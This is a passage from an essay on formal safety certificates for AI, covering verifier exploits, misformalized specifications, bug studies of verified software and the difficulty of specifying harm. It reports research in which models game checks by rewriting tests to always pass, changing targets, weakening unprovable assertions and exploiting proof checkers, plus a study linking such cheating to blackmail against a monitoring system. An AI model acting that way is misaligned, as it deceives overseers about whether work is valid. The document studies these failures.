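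Realistic values are hard to find. Ord and colleagues suggest that a published argument has more than a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, based on estimates of how many scientific papers deserve retraction. They add that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt left by the first. For the tank, a thermal fuse that cuts the power at 80°C could provide one. If the fuse fails 1% of the time, independently of any fault in the certificate, the bound on the risk of overheating falls from 0.0601 to 0.0006.

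### When few systems can pass honestly

The $\delta$ terms refer to accepted certificates, so they depend on how certificates get accepted. As with misformalized theorems, errors make up a larger share of accepted results when genuine successes are rare. Suppose developers generate many candidate controllers, and the verifier accepts an invalid certificate for one in 10,000 of them.

| Candidates that pass with a valid certificate | Invalid share of accepted certificates |
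|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 50% |

The verifier is the same in every row. At a success rate of 0.1%, $\delta_{\text{check}}$ is 0.09, more than the other three invented terms together, and the bound is 0.15. A checker a hundred times more reliable would reduce the bound to 0.06. The earlier impression that the checker hardly matters therefore holds only when honest success is reasonably common.

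A harder specification can likewise raise the share of passing controllers that rely on errors in the world model. Few ordinary controllers would do most of their heating in a nearly empty tank, but if the developers also demand a very high output, most of the controllers that pass may do this. A harder specification does not always have this effect, since the added requirement may also exclude the faulty cases. For example, a minimum fill level of 20% would make the controller's task harder but keep the tank within the range of the table.

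### What makes the failures carry over

In Bohrer's reactor proof, a person chose the controller and stated the theorem, and nobody trained a system to get proofs past KeYmaera X. A flaw in KeYmaera X could still have let a wrong proof through, but only by accident. The modelling errors that Selvaraj and colleagues describe are as possible here as in any other project, because people make them even when no optimizer is involved. Misformalization is therefore a risk for almost any safety certificate, whereas exploits of the checker are mainly a concern when someone has searched or trained for certificates that pass.

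Even then, exploits are not inevitable. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave eight models arithmetic puzzles, each with two editable files, one containing the puzzle and the other a program that tests the answer. Only two of the models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning rewarded them for passing the test. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test, 1.2% of them by cheating. Several of these models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96% of the puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B almost never did. Selecting training examples by whether they passed, as developers do with proofs, had kept the cheating attempts in the data.

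How a system can cheat depends on what it can change. In the same experiment, when a 3-billion-parameter model cheated, it always changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B instead rewrote the test so that it always passed. For the tank, the equivalents are raising the limit above 80°C and disabling the verifier. If the system can't change the files that contain the limit and the verifier, it can't do either. But an AI that helps write the world model, or produces the data people use to estimate the heating rate, can still influence what the certificate means.

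Feedback on failed attempts makes exploits easier to find. A verifier that lists the fill levels at which a certificate fails helps an honest engineer repair the controller. After enough attempts, though, the lists also show that no certificate has ever failed below 20%. A verifier that returns only yes or no reveals less, but makes honest mistakes harder to correct.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested how well models find loopholes in systems of rules. With historical regulations, models trained by reinforcement learning kept adapting after earlier loopholes had closed. Their recall, a measure of how many loopholes a method finds, was 61%, compared with 54% for picking the best of many samples. With fictional rules, recall was 52% for the trained models and 61% for sampling. The paper says training did better on the historical rules because they had several interacting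 loopholes. A safety specification for a complicated system may well have several interacting loopholes too.

Safety certificates also have an advantage over the theorems used to train provers. Developers can use one specification for many controllers, so experts can spend months on it, which would be impossible for each of a million training problems. The error rates of mathematical benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to the error rate of a carefully reviewed specification. However, an error in a shared specification affects every controller certified under it.

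The proof can leave out the AI. In the car that Selvaraj and colleagues studied, any driving system can propose an acceleration, and a small safety controller overrides it when necessary. Only the safety controller needs a proof, just as Moon and Varshney needed one only for the software around their agent.

For the tank, this would be a verified switch that turns the heater off above 75°C whatever the AI requests. The AI would not write the certificate, so it would not matter whether it had learned to exploit the verifier. Its training could still matter if the world model were wrong. An AI trained to maximize output might learn to run the tank nearly empty, and the temperature can rise by more than 5°C between two checks when the tank is that empty.

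### Trusting a prover that has learned to exploit a checker

Nobody has to trust the proof-writer as long as the verifier that decides on release is sound, even if the checker used in training was flawed.

A safety certificate is supposed to let people rely on a proof without knowing or trusting how developers trained the prover. This fails if the release verifier has the same flaw as the verifier used in training. Suppose a prover writes a valid certificate in 1% of its attempts and initially exploits the flaw in one attempt in 10,000. About 1% of its accepted certificates are then invalid. If training raises the exploit rate to 10% while the valid rate stays at 1%, about 91% are invalid. Acceptance by the same verifier is then much weaker evidence that a certificate is valid, and people would have to know and trust how the prover was trained.

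More often, developers will have fixed the known flaw but not others that nobody has found. It then matters whether the prover has learned one trick or a general tendency to look for exploits. DeepSeek's small model kept writing its old exploit after the original bug was gone, so it looks more like it had learned one trick.

The best recent evidence on this question comes from programming. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, using prompts that hinted at ways to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it behaved worse in unrelated situations, including one where it had the option of using blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. Its behavior in these situations did not worsen in training runs where it never learned to cheat.

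Describing cheating as acceptable in the training prompt made a large difference. The model still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny cite a replication of earlier work in which such prompts had no measurable benefit. They also trained the model beforehand on documents that present cheating as acceptable. The model then endorsed this view when asked, but reinforcement learning made it even more misaligned.

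Other experiments give mixed results. The cheating that Khalifa and colleagues observed carried over to HumanEval, a benchmark of ordinary programming problems. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. But in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks showed no misalignment on the main test, though an internal feature linked to misaligned behaviour became more active in GPT-4o.

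None of these experiments trained a theorem prover or tested one against a new proof checker. They make it plausible that a prover rewarded for one exploit would be more likely to try others, but they don't show how much more likely. Developers can make this uncertainty matter less by keeping the release verifier out of the training loop. Otherwise, every invalid certificate that passes may become training data, which would make the verifier's later acceptances weaker evidence that a certificate is valid.

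## What verified software shows about specifying real systems

Verified software is a useful middle case between theorems about numbers and certificates about human safety. Its proofs concern programs that run on real machines, but the properties they cover are narrow, for example that a compressed file can be restored exactly. People have used and attacked such programs for years, so there is a record of how they fail.

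### A compression library proved correct in Lean

Ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about the result, which is called lean-zip. A June 2026 slide deck from Lean presents it as a general-purpose AI having "proved the code correct". The main theorem concerns any data $x$ of less than a gigabyte and any compression level $\ell$:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x,\ell))=x.$$

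The slides give a newer form in which the caller sets the size limit.

This equation is weaker than it looks, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also doesn't specify what the decompressor does with a file the compressor did not produce, such as one from an attacker. The library does not depend on this equation alone, because it also has proofs about the compression format and checksums.

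The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a verified library. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then gave the agent standard tools for finding memory errors. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers (programs that feed software malformed input) ran the library 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but the test uncovered two bugs.

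One bug in lean-zip was in the code that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. The proofs were still correct, because nobody had stated a theorem about this part of the code.

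The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which compiled Lean programs depend. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime requests $24+n$, but 64-bit arithmetic starts again from zero at $2^{64}$. For the largest possible $n$,

$$24+(2^{64}-1)\equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The program therefore received a buffer of about 23 bytes and could write far past its end. The error affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. Proofs about Lean programs assume the runtime is correct, so they could not reveal it.

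A crafted archive could trigger either bug because the archive reader did not reject sizes larger than the archive itself, a requirement that fits in one line. This check would have stopped both attacks, but the runtime bug would have remained for other Lean programs.

The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the proofs themselves prevented bugs. The tools tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Claude credited Lean's type system, which also protects unverified Lean code.

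### The dispute over Cryspen's cryptography

Cryspen develops cryptographic libraries with formally verified parts. On 5 February 2026, cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software (2026), published several vulnerabilities in these libraries and questioned what "high assurance cryptography" meant. A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that bugs had repeatedly appeared in unverified components, but that nobody had yet found one in the verified code. He described two of the reported bugs, including one he had introduced himself. Symbolic Software objected that he had left out four others, including the two it considered most dangerous.

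The firm then published three claims about the verified part of Cryspen's library libcrux. All three concern the library's implementation of ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

The first is an error in the specification of decompression. ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3,328 to a few bits, and decompression scales them back up. For a value $y$ stored in $d$ bits, the standard requires

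$$\left\lfloor\frac{3329\,y+2^{d-1}}{2^d}\right\rfloor.$$

In its decompression formula, the specification adds 1,664 where the standard adds $2^{d-1}$. Someone apparently copied 1,664 from the compression formula, where it is correct because that formula divides by 3,329. With one bit ($d = 1$), the error makes 0 decompress to 832 instead of 0.

Symbolic Software's formulas confirm the error, but they contradict the claim that the specification and the standard disagree on every input at all five bit lengths it lists. At 11 bits, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible values, including 0.

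The second claim is that the specification of encryption adds polynomials in two different representations without first converting them to the same one. The third concerns a lemma in which a function that reads 12-bit numbers returns only 0 or 1, though the function can return anything up to 4,095.

According to Symbolic Software, the shipped code was correct in both places where the specification was wrong. A proof that the code meets the specification should therefore have failed. But F*, the language Cryspen uses for these proofs, lets developers admit a module, accepting its proofs unchecked, much as `sorry` does in Lean. Symbolic Software found that the default build settings admitted the modules that would have exposed the errors, and that no automated check in the repository overrode the setting for slow modules. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the modules as verified.

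This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that contributors must reverify all the code before Cryspen accepts a change. His post predates the three claims, so he was not responding to them. If the critic is right about the build settings, Bhargavan could still say that nobody had found a bug in verified code, because nobody had verified these modules. But that would do little to reassure a user who had relied on the documentation.

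Trying to complete the proofs would have exposed the mistake in the specification. The code and the specification compute different things, so a sound checker could not have accepted a proof that they match. Symbolic Software also argues that complete proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition, but that could happen only if the code shared the specification's error.

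*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi 2026, last revised in June) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in two Cryspen libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including a bug that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four are the three described above and a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. A security advisory reproduced by Endor Labs describes another ML-DSA bug, which made libcrux accept signatures that conforming software would reject. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counts sixteen vulnerabilities, but across six projects.

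The nine bugs were in unverified code, and Bhargavan reports a similar pattern in an older library, HACL*. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C stubs, which total only 1,800 lines, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified code.

### Three distributed systems, a compiler and an operating system kernel

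The best older evidence comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Chapar, for example, assumed a reliable network but used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages.
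- Three were in the verification tools. One program read only the first of the verifier's messages and missed a second one reporting a crash, so it could report success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. DeepSeek's software later made a similar mistake when it judged proofs by Lean's messages.
- Two were in specifications. In one of Chapar's test programs, an assertion repeated the condition under which it ran, so it was always true.

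They found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers agree.

IronFleet's developers dispute the other specification bug. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so the server no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed that the specification did not require filtering, but said they had known this and did not consider filtering part of the guarantee. Either way, a user who expected each request to take effect exactly once could not rely on the proof.

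One of the eleven shim-layer bugs shows how narrow a proved property can be. A function generated from Verdi's verified code crashed when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function ran out of stack memory, and the proof did not model memory use.

The absence of protocol bugs is less conclusive than it sounds, since such bugs are a minority even without verification. In a sample of 555 known bugs from four unverified systems, Fonseca and colleagues classed 12 as protocol bugs. If one counts only the categories closest to what the research systems do (communication, recovery, logging and protocol), protocol bugs are 12 of 58. With the same share, eleven bugs would include no protocol bug about 8% of the time:

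$$\left(1-\tfrac{12}{58}\right)^{11}\approx 0.08.$$

This comparison is rough because the deployed systems are larger and the researchers found the two sets of bugs in different ways, but it still suggests that verification helped.

Fonseca and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A verified component can violate its intended property only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching bug that hides it. Such a match is unlikely when people write the code and the specification somewhat independently.

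CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that compilation preserves a program's meaning. Fonseca and colleagues describe an earlier study that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. According to the blog post about lean-zip, CompCert's unverified front end had bugs, but its verified optimization passes had none.

The first proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, showed that about 10,000 lines of C code met a specification (*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, 2026). The proof did not cover compilation, so users also had to trust the compiler. Later proofs covered the compiled program and properties such as access control, but they still assume that the hardware behaves as its formal model does.

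### How often the proof itself failed

Three of these investigations sort their bugs clearly enough to combine:

| Investigation | Checked proof was invalid | Specification | Unchecked proof or verification tool | Unverified code or runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fonseca and colleagues | 0 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Kobeissi | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 4 | 22 |

No program in the 31 cases violated a property that a working checker had confirmed. About 71% of the bugs were in code or a runtime that the proofs assumed to be correct, and 16% were in specifications. This classification is debatable, since one could count lean-zip's archive bug as a missing specification, and IronFleet's developers would remove one bug from the specification category.

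These shares are probably a poor guide to where the errors are. Fuzzers detect crashes, but an inadequate specification doesn't cause any, so someone has to find it by reading. Kobeissi could recognize the errors in ML-KEM because a published standard gave the right formulas and the shipped code followed them. If the code had contained the same mistake and there had been no standard, there would have been no correct version to compare the specification with.

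The figures also depend on which projects were examined. Kobeissi was in a public dispute with Cryspen when he examined its libraries further. Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes and warn that their focus on source code and specifications may under-represent bugs elsewhere. The figures don't give a failure rate, because there is no count of verified systems that people examined just as closely without finding anything. The invalid column would not stay at zero forever, as the bug in Lean's kernel shows.

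### When a model writes the specification

In 2025, proofs were a bigger obstacle for AI models than specifications. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) set 189 programming tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o3 wrote a correct program for 72.6% of them and an adequate specification for 52.3%, but a valid proof for 4.9%. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) asked for all three at once, and models such as o3-mini succeeded less than 4% of the time.

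*CLEVER* (2025) uses a stricter test on 161 tasks. A model must first write a specification and prove it equivalent to one written by a person. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the human-written specification. The best systems in the original evaluation completed both stages for one task.

Proving has since become much easier for models. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, supplied the specifications and reported that success at pure verification in the language Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% within a year. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on CLEVER and found that 80 of its 161 human-written specifications were flawed. CLEVER's developers accepted all 80 findings.

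In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested model-written specifications without comparing them to a human specification. They checked whether a prover could show that a specification accepts correct pairs of inputs and outputs, and whether it could also show that the specification accepts wrong pairs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best result for specifications | Best result for proofs |
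|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 189 in Lean | 52.3% | 4.9% for o3, up to 20.1% after 64 rounds of feedback |
| *CLEVER*, original evaluation | 161 in Lean | 3 tasks | 14 tasks |
| *CLEVER*, rerun by Sosso and colleagues | 161 in Lean | 67 tasks proved equivalent | 105 tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | 164 in Rocq | 28% | Not scored separately |
| Bursuc and colleagues | 12,504 in three languages | Supplied | 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus, 82% in Dafny |

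Models' specifications score low partly because of how they are tested. In Yang and colleagues' test, the best model's specifications passed for 46 of the 164 tasks. Specifications written and cross-reviewed by experts passed the tests on correct pairs for only 50, because even the best prover could not complete the other proofs. For 159 CLEVER tasks, Claude wrote a specification that it later judged to be a defensible reading of the task. Sosso and colleagues inspected these judgments, but no independent panel scored them.

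The mistakes in CLEVER's human specifications resemble those in mathematical benchmarks. In 15 of them, the author wrote "the input is valid and the output is correct" instead of "if the input is valid, the output is correct". No program can meet the first version, because it is false for every invalid input. CLEVER's test for equivalence has a related weakness. For two specifications $P$ and $Q$, it asks whether the same programs $f$ satisfy both on all inputs $x$:

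$$\forall f.\;\big(\forall x.\,P(f,x)\big)\leftrightarrow\big(\forall x.\,Q(f,x)\big).$$

If no program can satisfy either one, the equivalence holds whatever they were meant to express. Claude proved two such empty equivalences.

Proof attempts exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. On most of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification. Claude did this on 34 tasks, GPT-5.4 on 33 and Kimi on 24. Fonseca and colleagues' reason for trusting verified components was that code is unlikely to contain an error matching one in its specification. That reason is weaker here because the agents wrote the programs from the flawed specifications.

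Models can also change what they are supposed to prove. In an example from *LiveFMBench* (2026), the task was to prove that every element of an array is zero. The model rewrote the assertion so that elements could also be one, and the verifier accepted the result. The program did set every element to zero, so the model had weakened a true assertion only because it could not prove it. The example does not show how often this happens.

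A specification can also make its proof trivial by spelling out the program. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes cases in which the implementation can be read directly from the specification, so the proof only shows that something equals itself. Any misunderstanding of the task in the specification then appears in the program too.

Larger programs have more places where such gaps can occur. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests models on real issues in existing software. An earlier version of its specification for one issue in the web framework Django accepted two incorrect programs. Both relied on information that a real program could get only through an extra query, which the specification did not count.

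Model-written specifications are already useful for finding bugs. *Specula* (2026) reports 249 bugs in 48 real systems, most of which a model checker found by searching for executions that violate the specification. The researchers reported 89 of them to developers, who have confirmed 68. Specification errors do limited damage here because developers can examine each alleged bug and dismiss false alarms. They can't catch an overly weak specification behind a safety certificate this way, because it produces no alarm to examine.

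## Are open-ended safety properties harder to specify than theorems?

An open-ended safety property, such as causing no serious harm to people, is harder to specify than almost any theorem. People have no agreed definition of serious harm to check a formal one against, and whether an action causes harm depends on facts that nobody can list in advance. But many useful safety properties are narrow, and some are about as easy to specify as a theorem. Safety engineers can also forbid more than necessary, an option mathematicians mostly lack, and often lose only some usefulness by doing so.

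### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the best case for a specification. For natural numbers, the whole statement is

$$\forall n\ge 3,\;\forall a,b,c\ge 1:\quad a^n+b^n\ne c^n.$$

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the proof in Lean in 11 days. It has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. As Pollack pointed out long before any such proof existed, a reader has to check only that line and a few elementary definitions.

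Even elementary definitions can mislead. When Ericson (2023), in *Will FLT be formalized soon?*, suggested that Terence Tao could formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in two weeks, Jireh Loreaux called the idea ludicrous at that point and added that people would still have to check the definitions. He posted a short file to show why. A hidden line in it redefines powers so that every power equals 1, so the theorem below it looks like Fermat's but means that 1 + 1 is not 1. Kyle Miller's version replaced the theorem with a trivial truth, and Lean's axiom report showed nothing unusual. Oliver Nash got Lean to accept 12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0, which looks like a counterexample to Fermat. The true difference is −1, but in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero.

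Anthropic's checks rule out such tricks. Comparator confirmed that the proved statement matches one in a reference file that imports only Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. A second kernel, nanoda, written independently in Rust, also accepted every declaration.

Kevin Buzzard, who has led a project to formalize the same theorem since 2024, checked the result. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool. Because of recent soundness bugs in Lean, he also asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned, which only defined a convenience tactic, and concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely. In his post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he explains that the proof follows an exposition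 from 1995, not the modern route his project has taken.

The intermediate theorems are less faithful to the literature. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare some of them with the papers they came from. Several are narrower than the originals, some because they cover only Frey curves, the curves that a counterexample to Fermat would produce. Asher found no mathematical error. In its documentation, Anthropic warns readers not to cite these results as the general classical theorems.

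Definitions that nobody has reviewed don't weaken the final theorem if they appear only inside its proof, even if there are thousands of them. An intermediate result only has to be true and strong enough for the next step, and Lean checks both. With a safety property such as "no serious harm", the difficult definitions are part of the statement itself, so people have to check that they mean what was intended.

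### Writing only inside one directory

Suppose an agent edits files for a software project and must write only inside the directory `/work`. An obvious formal version, that every path it writes to begins with `/work/`, is too weak. The path `/work/../home/notes.txt` meets this condition, but `..` means "go up one level", so the file is outside `/work`. A link inside `/work` that points elsewhere causes the same problem.

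A better version refers to the file itself and not to the text of the path. Let $e_i$ be the agent's $i$-th action and $s_i$ the state of the file system at that moment:

$$\forall i,f:\quad \text{writes}(e_i,f)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{every name of } f \text{ in } s_i \text{ lies in /work}.$$

The specification has to cover every name a file has, because a file can have several. If one name is inside the directory and another is outside, a write under the first changes what other programs read under the second. Creating, renaming or deleting a file counts as a write to the directory that lists it.

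The condition still has a small gap. If someone deletes a file while the agent has it open, the file has no names left, so the condition is vacuously true. Requiring at least one name closes the gap but also forbids a common, harmless way of using temporary files, in which a program creates and opens a file, then immediately deletes its name. Programmers can work around this restriction.

After two corrections, the specification is nearly right. Programmers wrote the file system's rules, so they can look up what a write does. A tester can also try hostile paths and check whether anything outside has changed. The specification resembles the rule Moon and Varshney proved for their agent software.

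The rule is also modest, because it was only meant to cover what the agent itself writes. The agent could write a script in `/work` that deletes a developer's other files when she runs it, and the specification would still hold and still be faithful.

### Causing no serious harm to people

A natural first attempt limits the probability that anyone gets hurt. Let $I_p$ mean that person $p$ suffers a serious injury within the next year, and let $\pi$ be the agent's policy:

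$$\Pr(\exists p:\, I_p\mid\pi)\le\varepsilon.$$

In a realistic world model, no agent can meet this requirement, not even one that is switched off, because people will have accidents anyway. An author could make the requirement achievable by modelling only the people in one building, but then it wouldn't cover anyone else. The requirement also omits harm that isn't physical, such as losing one's savings to fraud, and injuries that happen after the year ends.

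A second attempt compares the agent with one that does nothing, whose policy is $\pi_0$. ARIA's Nora Ammann hopes that specifications will be able to express a similar comparison:

$$\forall p:\quad \Pr(I_p\mid\pi)-\Pr(I_p\mid\pi_0)\le\varepsilon.$$

Ordinary accidents now cancel out, but small risks to many people can add up. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the agent could expose each of the world's 8 billion people to that extra risk and cause 8,000 expected injuries. An agent that monitors hospital patients and ignores an alarm would pass, because doing nothing would have been just as bad. So would two copies of an agent that both give an attacker the same dangerous instructions. The comparison for each copy assumes that the other still helps the attacker, so neither appears to raise the risk.

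The same formula wrongly forbids booking a skiing holiday for a customer who knows that people break their legs on such holidays.

The third attempt tries to repair all of this. Let $\Pi$ be the behaviour of all copies of the agent together, and let $b$ be what careful people would do in their place. Let $h_p$ be the severity of the harm to person $p$, of any kind and at any time, leaving out risks that $p$ has validly accepted. The notation $[x]^+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

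$$\sum_p\big[\mathbb{E}(h_p\mid\Pi)-\mathbb{E}(h_p\mid b)\big]^+\le\varepsilon.$$

Adding up the risk to everyone accounts for small risks spread across many people. Ignoring the alarm now counts as harm, because a careful nurse would have responded. The skiing holiday is allowed.

Now suppose the agent dispatches ambulances. A careful person would send the only ambulance to whoever called first, but the agent sends it to a second caller, whose heart has stopped. The expected harm to the first caller rises by 0.02 and the expected harm to the second falls by 0.3. The formula counts only the rise, so it forbids the decision if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.02. Dropping the $[\;]^+$ would give a total of −0.28 and allow the decision, but it would also allow an agent to kill one person to save two.

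Excusing the agent because a careful dispatcher would have made the same choice requires $b$ to contain the right decision for every emergency, which is most of what the specification was supposed to define. "Validly accepted" is no easier to define, since the agent may have talked the person into accepting the risk. The formula also still misses cases where two companies' agents independently help the same attacker.

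### What the statement means and how much there is to read

Mathematicians agree about whole numbers and powers, so they can settle whether a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem is right. Programmers can do nearly the same for the directory rule. The attempts to define harm can only be checked against people's judgements about particular cases. People disagree about some of those cases, so a formula might match one person's idea of harm perfectly and still be wrong according to another.

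Some mathematical problems are less clear than Fermat's theorem. Nobody knows which version of Problem 124 Erdős had in mind, but people had only two precise questions to choose between, whereas the debate over harm has no such short list. Settling the intended meaning is much harder for open-ended safety properties than for theorems, but about as easy for the directory rule.

The formulas for harm rely on many more definitions than Fermat's theorem does, and a reader has to check those too. The third attempt fits on one line, as Fermat's theorem does, but the theorem only requires defining a few elementary operations. The definitions for harm include the severity of every kind of loss, what counts as valid consent, and what a careful person would do in every role an agent might have.

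This matters because a certificate is valuable partly for the reading it saves. The Next Web priced the roughly six billion tokens that Claude wrote for the Fermat proof at $300,000, using the list price of a comparable model. Developers can pay for a longer proof without anyone having to read it, but somebody has to read the definitions, even if they run to thousands of pages. This also puts open-ended safety properties at a clear disadvantage.

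### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Fermat's Last Theorem needs no world model, since facts about whole numbers do not depend on measurements. The directory rule needs a model of a file system. A harm specification needs a model of how an agent's actions affect people's bodies and circumstances, and how people react.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, argues that formal verification cannot give strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to physical things only if people have symbolic rules that describe how those things behave. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules.

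Steve Omohundro replied that fundamental physics already accounts for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have precise models of materials, fluids and circuits. The point about fundamental physics doesn't help much, because nobody can work out the course of an infection from equations about particles, and engineers usually rely on approximations that they have tested in particular settings. His better argument is that engineers can design machines that are easy to verify, so they don't need to verify arbitrary ones.

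Ammann answers that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might allow any temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the actual value. If the real temperature stays below 50, anything proved for all the allowed temperatures will hold in reality. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can happen and perhaps much that can't.

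That works well when engineers know a useful limit, such as how hard a car can accelerate, but they don't know one for human psychology. Another critic asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of it. A model that allows every way people might react to a message would include someone who reads it and does something disastrous, so the verifier would have to block almost every message.

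Defenders also say that Dickson attacks a more ambitious proposal than theirs. Omohundro describes his aim as infrastructure that AI systems can't break into, with software free of security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secret keys. He is not proposing to prove that a general AI system always behaves safely.

This is a fair answer for such projects, whose specifications are more like the directory rule than a ban on harm. But Dalrymple and colleagues' highest level of specification covers everything people might want, and Tegmark and Omohundro illustrated their proposal with an attack using an engineered virus. Dickson's objection applies to those ambitions. Even within software, a requirement about a program's effects on other systems is much harder than one about the program itself. A programmer can prove that a program never writes past the end of its own memory, but proving that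 it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would require a model of that server, including the bug.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, and was offered co-authorship. He objects that formal verification moves the problem without solving it, because people then have to ask whether the specification and the world model are right instead of whether the AI system is safe. He also complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important.

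Omohundro replied that a complex system without a proof probably has weaknesses, and that powerful AI will find them. He said he does not claim that verification makes safety easy. One of Hatfield-Dodds's examples was a machine that makes DNA. Omohundro answered that a biosafety board would list the safe sequences and the machine would refuse all others, and that nobody had proposed having software decide which sequences are dangerous.

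The list shows how moving a problem can help. Experts can spend months on a list and consult others, and an AI system can't argue with a machine that only compares sequences. But the board still has to judge whether each sequence is safe. The machine will also reject every new sequence until the board approves it, which is a serious restriction for a research laboratory.

The new problem is clearly easier than the old one for the directory rule, but for harm, the third formula replaced one undefined word with several that are just as hard to define. Advocates can fairly say that verified components confine the remaining errors to the specification and the world model, where people know to look, but this helps only if people can recognize the errors there.

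Hatfield-Dodds also finds it odd to monitor a system for anomalies if its safety is really guaranteed. But monitoring makes sense because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and a monitor can test that. His point still shows that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for a conditional result. Ammann does not present the approach as a complete solution to AI risk, and argues only that it deserves serious investment.

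He has also asked for a demonstration and called the proposals vaporware. One defender thought this was unfair because the framework's main paper was less than a year old. ARIA later moved towards cybersecurity, which fits the critic's view of where the methods are useful, although ARIA gave other reasons for the move.

The largest difference between mathematics and open-ended safety is probably that safety depends on a world model. This hardly matters for the directory rule. To specify harm, people need a model that includes every relevant danger and still lets the agent do something useful, and nobody has shown how to build one.

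### How errors come to light

People usually discover that a mathematical statement is false when they try to prove it. On the last day of the Fermat run, after another agent objected, Claude rechecked its argument for a lemma it had already approved and found that part of the lemma was false. It had cancelled a common factor from both sides of an equation where this is not allowed. On a clock face, for example, doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock, so cancelling the doubling would wrongly imply that 1 and 7 are equal. If nobody had noticed the mistake, the agents would have wasted time on a proof that they could not complete.

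A suspiciously short proof of a famous theorem is a sign that something is wrong. The bogus proof from Trail of Bits could fool the editor but not a mathematician. A statement that is too weak gives no such sign. Nobody knows how long a proof that an agent causes no serious harm should be, so a short one might mean that the specification is vacuous or that the agent is simple and well designed.

The flaw behind the bogus proof also shows why it helps to have two definitions of the same thing. When a program tried to read one byte at an enormous position in a text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code gave the entire text. Anyone who compared the two could see that something was wrong. A specification of harm can't be checked this way, because there is no second, trusted definition of harm to compare it with.

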